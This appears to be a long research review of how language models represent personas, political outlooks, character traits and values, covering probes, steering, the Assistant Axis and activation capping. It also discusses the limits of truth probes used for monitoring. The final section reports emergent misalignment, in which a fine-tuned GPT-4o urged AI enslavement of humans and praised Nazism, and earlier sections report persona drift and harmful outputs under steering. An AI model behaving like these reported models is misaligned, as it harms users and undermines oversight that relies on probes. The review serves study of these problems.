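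With an empty system prompt, all five cosines were between −0.03 and 0.10.

Some of this may be little more than self-reference, because telling the model that it is a liberal gives it an obvious reason to connect "liberal" with "us". Contrasts that the prompt doesn't mention are better evidence of an outlook. Under the liberal persona, "collective" (as opposed to "individual") aligned with "successful" (0.38), "strong" (0.35) and "good" (0.29), while under the conservative persona it was almost unrelated to all three. Under the conservative persona, "hard" (as opposed to "soft") aligned with "good" at 0.29, compared with about zero under the liberal persona, and its alignment with "strong" and "certain" roughly doubled. "Masculine" also aligned weakly with "strong" (0.18) and "good" (0.11) under the conservative persona.

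Kozlowski and colleagues note that these differences match earlier research on American politics. The two sides differ most in their feelings about the parties, and other researchers trace the divide to disagreement over equality versus individualism and over ideas about gender, strictness and care. The one-sentence prompts don't include these further differences, so the model must have learned them in training.

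The personas had little effect in the earliest layers. The opposing patterns appeared about halfway through the model and became stronger after that.

The researchers took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so what they measured as the representation of a word like "unions" may also include the beginning of what the persona will say about unions. When they instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between the personas had nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95) but were about half as large. The persona therefore changes the representations at earlier tokens too, but the change is strongest where the answer begins.

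### More than one added direction

Researchers often treat a persona as a single direction, sometimes called a persona vector, that they can add to the model's activations. Kozlowski and colleagues' results don't fit the simplest version of that idea. If a persona added the same vector p to the representation of every word, p would cancel out of every axis:

(positive word + p) − (negative word + p) = positive word − negative word

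If the personas affected every word in the same way, the axes and the cosines between them would not change. The cosines did change, so the personas must affect different words differently.

An invented example with two-entry activations shows how a persona can change the angle between the political and moral axes. Without a persona, "liberal" is at (1, 0), "conservative" at (−1, 0), "good" at (0, 1) and "bad" at (0, −1). The political axis ("liberal" minus "conservative") is (2, 0) and the moral axis ("good" minus "bad") is (0, 2), so their cosine is zero. A persona that adds (3, 5) to all four words changes neither axis. But if a liberal persona moves "liberal" to (1, 0.5) and "conservative" to (−1, −0.5), the political axis becomes (2, 1), and its cosine with the moral axis rises to 0.45.

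In this example the words move along only one dimension, which could be called approval, by an amount that depends on the word. Something similar may explain much of the real result. The five axes in the table all run from favourable to unfavourable, and such axes overlap a great deal. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Kozlowski and Boutyline found that three components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among 32 axes. If the axes were unrelated, three components would account for about 9%. The largest component corresponded closely to positive versus negative. A persona could therefore change hundreds of relations between concepts mainly by changing how favourably the model represents each concept. This would still strongly support the second link, since much of a person's moral outlook consists of what they approve of across many subjects.

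The cancellation argument also applies only to the layer where the researchers measured the axes. A single vector added at an early layer could affect different words differently after later layers process it. To test this, researchers could add a persona vector at an early layer, without any persona prompt, and measure the axes at the same later layer as before.

If relations between concepts depend on the persona, a direction found under one persona may have different associations under another. Tam's party direction, for example, comes from tweets that the model read without a political persona. Under the conservative persona, the same direction might relate differently to "good" and "bad".

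### Other models and partisan text

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven more instruction-tuned models. The full set included Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the cosine between every pair of axes under the liberal persona and subtracted the corresponding cosine under the conservative persona. The 33 axes form 528 pairs, which gave 528 differences per model. Across pairs of models, these differences had an average correlation of 0.84. The subtraction removes associations that both personas share, such as "kind" being near "good", so those associations alone don't explain the correlation.

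The researchers then compared the models with real partisan writing. They used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained it separately on liberal and conservative collections of news articles, podcasts and campaign emails, each containing about 69 million words. The differences between the two sets of word2vec axes correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the language models' personas. They chose the word2vec settings after trying several, which may have made the match look slightly better than it is.

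Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt leads the model to build representations like those it would have if it had learned only from texts by the persona's political side. The match with word2vec supports this, but it doesn't show that the model represents a person, because word2vec doesn't represent authors and learns only from which words occur together.

Unlike word2vec, a language model contains both sides' patterns at once, and one sentence about the speaker determines which appears. The words and questions were the same under both personas, so an association with the topic cannot explain the difference. A looser association could still explain it, if "conservative Republican" in the prompt activates whatever usually appears near those words.

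Both correlations include the 32 pairs that involve the liberal–conservative axis, where the personas differ most. Repeating the comparisons without those pairs would show how well the less obvious differences match.

### Steering along one axis to change another

Kozlowski and colleagues next tested whether the rearranged axes affect the model's answers. They asked the model which pole of an axis it associated more with a word, such as "good" or "bad", while steering it along a different axis, such as soft–hard. The resulting change in the answer is called a spillover. Kozlowski and Boutyline had found that, in models without a persona, spillovers are larger between axes that align more closely.

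The steering vector was a third as long as the activation, and the researchers added it at the last token of the prompt. They tested all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes, averaging over 1,000 words for each. They then checked which set of cosines best predicted each persona's spillovers.

| Source of the cosines | Correlation with liberal persona's spillovers | Correlation with conservative persona's spillovers |
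|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own cosines gave the best predictions, but the opposite persona's cosines also did fairly well because most relations between words stay the same. For example, "lawyer" is close to "attorney" under either persona. A more specific test compared the differences between personas. When two axes were closer under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along the first also tended to affect the second more under the liberal persona (r = 0.69).

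This ties the axes to the model's judgments, but it may be weaker evidence about the persona than it seems. If the researchers steered each persona with its own axes, the liberal persona's vector for "liberal" already contained a component of "good", so adding it might make the answer "good" more likely under any persona. Steering the conservative persona with the liberal persona's axes would show whether the persona also changes how the model uses a given direction.

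### Fixed probes for truth and morality

Developers hope to use probes to monitor models, for example to detect when a model represents its own statement as false. Such a probe is reliable only if the model represents truth in the same way in every context. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes under an empty system prompt and then applied them unchanged under the political personas.

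The training material was deliberately uncontroversial. The truth set contained 9,192 statements based on Wikipedia articles, in pairs that differ by a detail, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. The morality set contained 8,000 first-person actions, also in pairs, such as telling a supervisor truthfully or falsely that one is too sick to work.

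The researchers trained three kinds of probe: an ordinary linear probe, one that used eight SAE features, and one built from the representations of hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "false". They included the third to guard against accidental differences in wording.

The probes were 94% to 99% accurate for truth and about 99% for morality on uncontroversial statements outside the training set. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the SAE probe for truth fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

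The controversial items were 360 factual claims on 12 topics, such as election fraud and COVID-19, and 300 actions on 30 topics, such as abortion and gun ownership. They came in opposing pairs, each with one item labeled liberal and the other conservative. The labels are GPT-5-mini's predictions of which group would endorse each item, rather than survey results.

The personas had their clearest effect on conservative moral stances. Depending on the probe, the median probability that such a stance was acceptable was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. The probes were the same for both personas, so the difference must come from how the model represented the stance.

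The personas shifted the probes' ratings of factual claims less evenly. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. The probes rated claims that conservatives tend to endorse as more likely to be true under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but still classified many of them as untrue.

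The model's own answers showed the same limit. Even when assigned a conservative Republican persona, it rarely denied that climate change is real. This could be because post-training discourages false statements whoever the speaker is, or because the model has such strong evidence on the subject that a one-sentence persona can't outweigh it. The liberal claims also had an advantage, because the model tends to endorse liberal positions when it has no persona.

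Kozlowski and colleagues ran the linear and word-based probes on all eight models. One result was significant in the wrong direction: Gemma 3 4B's linear probe rated conservative factual claims as more likely to be true under the liberal persona than under the conservative one.

These results count against the fixed-values rival to author inference for most of the moral questions and support it for climate change.

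### Other contexts that shift truth directions

Other kinds of context besides a persona affect truth probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements alone and on the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so asking the model to judge a statement was enough to change the direction that separates true from false, even though the speaker stayed the same.

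In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed one or more premises before the statement they were testing. For example, the statement that New York's days are shortest in December might follow the premise that December is during the winter for New York. They trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7b without such premises. The probe gave statements an average probability of truth of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them.

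The probe should respond only to relevant premises like these, but it also responded to irrelevant ones. On average, premises made of random letters moved the probability about as much as relevant ones did, and unrelated premises moved it 90% as much. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced both figures to between 50% and 60%. The direction had some influence on the model's processing. In Llama-2-13b, moving a premise towards "false" along the direction lowered the probability of a statement that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points.

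Kozlowski and colleagues' two persona prompts are almost identical in length and form, yet they moved the probes in opposite directions that match each persona's politics. The shifts therefore can't be mainly an effect of adding text. But Schouten and colleagues found that even random letters can move a truth probe, which is a good reason to compare any persona with several irrelevant prompts before interpreting a small shift.

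In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied roles that develop during a conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Factual and non-factual answers to new questions swapped sides along this direction, and ethical and unethical answers did the same along a similar direction for ethics.

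These directions might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually also the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to separate facts from expected answers. They applied it to two existing conversations, inserted into the model's context as if the model had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

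The new direction flipped too, but mainly for questions related to the conversation. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy on related questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model alternated between sides.

Two science fiction stories had much less effect, even though one was about a language model becoming conscious. This suggests that the effect depends on the speaker's role and not on topic alone, but the comparison is rough, because there were only two stories and they differed from the conversations in many ways. The effect was stronger in larger models, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change.

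The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering along a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty context made it answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation, but not after the one about consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their main measurements come after the model has read an answer, so these measurements can't show that the factuality direction causes anything.

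Kozlowski and colleagues did not use the opposite-day control. They took their readings just before the model answered, so their probes may have detected which answer the persona was about to give. High accuracy on uncontroversial statements doesn't rule this out, because a liberal and a conservative would both answer those correctly. Training a probe with opposite-day examples and then testing it under the political personas would help separate a change in the expected answer from a change in what the model represents as true.

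Probes might be more reliable across contexts if they used only the main directions along which personas differ. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that probes for deception and sycophancy usually transferred better to new datasets when limited to these directions.

### Historical figures and settled facts

The best evidence that a persona can change a model's answers without changing much of what it represents as true comes from historical characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) assigned Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types of person from past eras. For each character, they wrote two kinds of false statement on the same topics: those the character would have believed, such as that light travels through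 a "luminiferous aether", and those the character would have rejected.

With a detailed system prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test. For all 15 characters, the truth probe scored falsehoods the character believed slightly higher relative to other falsehoods, but still classified them as false. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character also changed little. When researchers challenged the fine-tuned model on one of the character's false beliefs, it defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same era. It often retracted the belief while still speaking as the character.

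Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that distinguished the falsehoods a character would believe from those it would reject. It was at almost exactly 90 degrees to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the model seems able to represent what a character such as Darwin believed separately from what is true.

These findings differ from the large swings in Kozlowski and colleagues' probes, but the two studies asked about different subjects. The existence of the aether is a settled question, and in their probes, too, personas had little effect on settled questions. The largest swings were in moral judgments about disputed actions, which have no agreed answer. A persona would plausibly have the most influence on these judgments, which are also the part of an outlook that matters most for author inference.

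The studies also measured activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read it at the end of the whole prompt, closer to the answer. If part of the political effect comes from the model preparing its answer, the effect would be weaker at the earlier point. Measuring both sets of statements at both points would show how much of the contrast comes from the subject of the statements and how much from the point of measurement.

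### An instructed persona is not an inferred author

Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment is a strong test of the second link because it changes only the speaker and then measures an outlook on subjects that the speaker's description doesn't mention. Like the experiments that name a politician, it skips the first link. A weak or uncertain guess about who wrote an unsigned text might have a much smaller effect than a direct instruction. All eight models are also instruction-tuned, which may make them especially responsive to this kind of prompt.

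In another part of their study, Sturgeon and colleagues came closer to testing inference. They gave the model up to 32 questions and answers in which a character describes details of his or her life, instead of naming the character. The more details the model had, the more it adopted the character. With all 32, the truth probe again favoured the falsehoods the character would have believed, by about half as much as with the system prompt (0.46 compared with 0.86). Neutral facts, or details from several other characters, did not have this effect.

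Here the model had to identify the speaker from clues, and the change extended to beliefs the clues did not state. But the effect was small and concerned outdated science rather than politics or morals. A political version could replace Kozlowski and colleagues' one-sentence prompt with a stranger's answers about work, family and hobbies, then measure whether "liberal" moves towards or away from "good".

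## Directions for character traits and for the assistant's own character

Researchers can label politicians by their votes and news outlets by their ratings, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how cruel, cautious or eager to please a speaker is. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others got around this by having a language model act out a trait from a short description, then comparing its activations with and without the trait. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. Other researchers have since used the method to map hundreds of characters, including the assistant.

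### From a description to a direction

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, explains how to build a persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy:

1. The researcher describes the trait in words, for example as excessive agreeableness and flattery.
2. A capable language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait, and the other tells the model to avoid it.
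3. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each response at a chosen layer, averages again over each group of responses, and subtracts the average without the trait from the average with it.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed this recipe with five pairs of prompts and forty questions per trait. They kept half of the questions for testing and had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards carelessness produced a score of 84 at layer 20, but below 18 at layers 15 and 25.

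The prompts used to extract persona vectors tell the model which character to play, so the model doesn't have to infer the character from text, which is the first step of author inference. The vectors also come from text that the model writes in character, so a vector for flattery, for example, may represent flattering wording as well as the speaker's tendency to flatter.

### Steering, monitoring and fine-tuning

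Lambert illustrates steering with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme and harmful content.

Researchers also use the same vector for monitoring. Projecting the activation at a prompt's last token onto it gives a score that predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. This is more relevant to author inference than steering is, because the model produces the activation itself, before writing anything. The prediction is weaker evidence when the prompt openly asks for flattery, since the score may then reflect only the instruction. A prompt that only hints at a flatterer would be a better test.

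Developers can also use persona vectors to screen fine-tuning data. They compare each example's activations along the vector with the model's usual activations, and flag examples likely to shift the model's character. According to Lambert, this catches problems that ordinary content filters miss.

A related method limits the shift during training. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 1 and the answers in its training data correspond to a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's score towards 5. If the developers add 4 along the vector during training, the model is already about as sycophantic as the data, so training changes its weights little in that direction. When the developers stop adding the vector, the score falls back to about 1. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but uses an instruction instead of the vector.

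### Adding and subtracting personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension. This table shows how strongly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expressed six of the traits when the researchers steered it with the matching vector.

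| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model is already so dependable that steering can barely raise its score. Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training, which they think makes the model resist the trait. But a poor vector would also produce low scores. If the model would not act selfishly even when instructed to in a system prompt, its two groups of responses would hardly differ, and the vector would capture little of the trait.

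Some trait vectors can be combined with little interference. Steering with "inventive" and "nervous" together produced scores of 87.9 and 44.8 for the two traits, almost the same as steering with each alone. The researchers also steered with "outgoing" at a constant strength while varying "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This was an easy test, because agreeableness was already at 91 without the "compassionate" vector and had little room to rise.

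Other vectors overlap. "Calm" and "dependable" have a cosine similarity of 0.75, "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, and "nervous" and "careless" 0.60. "Calm" and "careless" belong to different dimensions, but their similarity is −0.71, not far from the −0.84 between the intended opposites "outgoing" and "solitary". Lambert calls the similarities between dimensions small, which is not true of these pairs.

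The overlap affects behaviour less than you would expect from the cosines. Steering towards "nervous" at a strength of 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points but carelessness by only 15.4. Side effects add up when directions are combined. At a strength of 1, "inventive" raised carelessness by 0.7 points and "nervous" by 7.7, while steering towards both raised it by 8.4.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the overlaps come from stereotypes in the training data, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. The assistant's own character may also contribute. A post-trained model is already calm and dependable, so telling it to drop either trait may push it away from the same default.

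### A map of 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that default in *The Assistant Axis*. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 characters, from gamers and consultants to oracles and hive minds. They then had three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play each one. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses.

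Another model classified each response as fully adopting the role, partly adopting it while still identifying as an AI, or not adopting it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of the full and partial responses separately, so one character could have two vectors. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues analysed the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters, but only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. They suggest that much of the rest concerns content and syntax.

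The largest component was nearly the same in all three models. Characters' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were near one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants near the other. The later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

Lu and colleagues then recorded each model answering the same questions without an assigned character. Of the ten largest components, the default assistant was extreme only on the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme characters at the ends, it was 0.03 from one end of that component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine. The characters most similar to it included the generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. In Gemma and Llama, the least similar included the fool, zealot and narcissist.

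The researchers defined the Assistant Axis by subtracting averages instead of using the component itself:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over fully played characters

At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the largest component. The direction can be computed for any model, but the largest component might represent something else in another model.

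The way Lu and colleagues sorted the responses may partly explain the largest component. There were at least 377 vectors for 275 characters, so at least 102 must come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. Part of the component may therefore just separate partial from full role-play. But a second map, built from 240 traits instead of characters, shows that character traits matter too. Its largest component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Having calm and conscientious at the same end fits the overlap that Feng and colleagues found between "calm" and "dependable".

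### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues had the models play 50 characters close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or debugger, and steered them along the axis. Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still identifying as AI. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant, its economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and its debugger introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Llama's new identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman, while Gemma's were more often nonhuman. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

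Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the models' harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, usually without an outright refusal. The researchers tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a prompt that assigned a persona likely to comply. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the persona. When Llama played a violent eco-extremist, for example, it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks without steering, but with steering it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

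### Which conversations cause drift

A model can also move away from the assistant during a conversation without anyone steering it. Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. In each setup, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

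| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a specific, limited task | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message. The data fit this account better than Lambert's, in which the drift builds up turn by turn. The content of the latest message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted how far the response would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). A long conversation can still move the model far from where it started, because each user message depends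 on what came before.

Author inference would predict this drift if the model re-estimates from each new message what kind of speaker should reply. But users also requested different kinds of text in the messages that caused drift, and a reply about grief differs from one about code whoever writes it. Keeping the request fixed and changing only the user's tone would distinguish the two explanations.

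Distance from the assistant also moderately predicted later harm. Models answered a harmless question in one of 275 roles and were then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The axis shows that the model has left its usual character but not whether the new one is good or bad, since angels and demons were about equally far away and demons gave more harmful answers.

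### Keeping activations within a range

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum score along the axis and leaves any activation above that minimum unchanged:

new activation = old activation + max(0, minimum − score) × axis

The axis has length one, so if the minimum is 3, capping adds 2 along the axis to an activation that scores 1 and leaves one that scores 5 unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping never changes the activations of a model that is already behaving as the assistant.

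The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of scores in their collection of responses, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings by comparing results on the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

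They also replayed individual conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and came to want to leave the world behind. The original model encouraged this, while the capped model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. In another, Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in insider trading, but refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives. Capping can therefore change what a character will do without preventing the model from playing it.

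### The axis in base models

The Assistant Axis already has a meaning before post-training, which is the most important finding for author inference. In a base model, any such direction must come from the people and characters in the training documents.

Lu and colleagues support this with two experiments. In one, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that the post-trained version had written, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The main components were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. This shows that the base model, when processing another model's text, distinguishes between the same kinds of speaker. It may only be distinguishing their styles, since a bard's answers look very different from a consultant's.

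The other experiment tested what the axis does by taking it from post-trained models and using it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers gave the models openings that reveal nothing about the speaker, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

Steering towards the assistant made the speakers more likely to describe supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and to call themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They were much less likely to describe a religious or spiritual purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model and picks up further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

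This is stronger evidence about speakers than most of the political steering experiments provide, because the openings name no person or topic and a single direction changes both the speaker's occupation and temperament. The model could still be associating the word "consultant" with the word "helpful", but that explanation is less plausible when the text contains neither word.

The result does not show that a base model would use this direction without steering. The axis came from post-trained models, and the steering experiment covers only two base models. The ICML conference version of *The Assistant Axis* leaves the base-model finding out of its abstract, but its lay summary still connects the axis with helpful, professional people.

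Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. This is further evidence that post-training builds the assistant from components the base model already had, because an autoencoder trained before post-training should describe new components badly.

### From character to moral outlook

A moral outlook determines what someone counts as wrong and how they weigh one concern against another, such as preventing suffering against respecting authority. A direction for "evil" or "sycophancy" is not enough to represent one. Two equally kind people can disagree about abortion or taxes, and a sycophant's opinions depend on who is listening.

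Personality traits can still affect morally important behaviour, sometimes in ways their names do not suggest. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen with each of their vectors and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate was 25.3% without steering, 29.8% with "inventive" and 20.5% with "consistent", the opposite end of the same dimension. With "self-interested" it was almost unchanged, at 25.9%. These differences are small and do not show what the model would consider right or wrong.

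To test the step from character to outlook, researchers need directions for moral concerns themselves. They have looked for these using two theories from psychology.

### Directions for moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory describes moral judgment in terms of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions that correspond to these concerns in seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It is the most useful study here because it compares base and post-trained models and tests the directions on several questionnaires.

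The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios describing moral violations for each moral foundation. As a control, they used scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. They subtracted average activations to find a direction for each foundation, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

All five directions separated the posts to a statistically significant degree in all seven base models, so post-training does not create them. But the separation was weak, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though the researchers chose the best layer for each direction. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the strongest result corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, far below the 0.935 of Tam's probe for political party. The separation was weak partly because the test was hard, since the directions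 came from short invented scenarios and the posts were ordinary online writing.

Post-training strengthened the signal for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five signals in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, steering moved the answers steadily in the expected direction, though often only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slopes imply that the strongest steering moved the answers by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the post-trained model and by less than 0.1 in the base model. The test is also close to circular, because it uses a direction derived from scenarios about suffering to change answers to questions about suffering.

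Yu and colleagues ran a more demanding test with other questionnaires, which covered general values and political ideology. They subtracted the activations for authority scenarios from those for care scenarios and steered along the difference. People who put care above authority tend to be more liberal and to value tradition and conformity less, so the researchers expected steering towards care to shift answers in the same way.

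The answers about values moved as predicted in 76% of 84 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some of the scores are partly made up of others, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would be. Political self-placement moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models, fewer than expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues attribute the political result to the noise in a single question and to post-training that discourages models from stating their politics. Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because the two Llama base models also failed. Their conclusion that steering reliably changes political ideology does not follow from these numbers. Steering along the moral direction shifts related values in most models, but does not reliably produce the political identity that goes with those values in people.

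### A circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Values that tend to go together, such as benevolence and concern for all people, are close together, while conflicting values, such as independence and conformity, are on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions for these values in language models follow the same arrangement.

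Their version has 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory then predicts how similar any two directions should be:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the values)

Neighbouring values should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values −1. To find the directions, the researchers used 200 questions per value, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral. They subtracted the average direction from each of the 20 before comparing them, which removed whatever the values had in common. This table shows the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities in two versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

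| Method | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Subtracting averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Using features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimise directly for the desired answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The best correlation is moderate but very unlikely to be due to chance. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ is probably too small, because the 190 pairs all come from the same 20 directions. The pattern held when the researchers paraphrased all the questions and answers, so it does not depend on exact wording.

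In the last row of the table, vectors that the researchers optimised directly for the desired answers changed the target value about as well as the others, but their arrangement bore almost no relation to the circle. Vectors that did follow the circle also had more human-like side effects, because steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. This matters for steering in general, since a researcher who measured only the target value would miss the difference. Successful steering towards "benevolence" is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted a benevolent person's outlook.

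The weaker match after post-training could arise because base models represent a wide range of people and post-training favours one of them. Alternatively, the post-trained model may organise values in some other coherent way. Yu and colleagues found mixed results for moral foundations, so post-training may not always weaken this structure.

Neither study shows that a moral direction represents the speaker's own values. A scenario about a cruel parent involves the moral foundation of care regardless of who describes it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar contrast, training probes to distinguish sentences about each moral foundation from matched neutral ones. Such probes detect that a moral concern is present without showing that the author shares it, since a person who mocks concern for animals is also writing about care.

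*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) comes closer to addressing whose values a direction represents. Its method extracts one direction for the values a model expresses by itself and another for the values it is prompted to express, then splits them into shared and separate parts. Researchers could use the same approach to connect character with outlook, by moving a base model along the Assistant Axis, with no moral subject in the prompt, and measuring whether its judgments about care, authority and tradition change together as they would from one person to another.

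## Persona features that appear after harmful fine-tuning

Researchers must choose a trait before they can build a persona vector for it. In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning gives an assistant a broadly harmful character that nobody described to it, so researchers can search its activations for whatever changed without choosing a trait first. Finding a character that the model had already learned in pre-training would support author inference, because a few thousand bad answers on one subject would have been enough to bring that character out.

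### Insecure code and its side effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that was not pointed out. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and near zero for weaker models.

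These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance.

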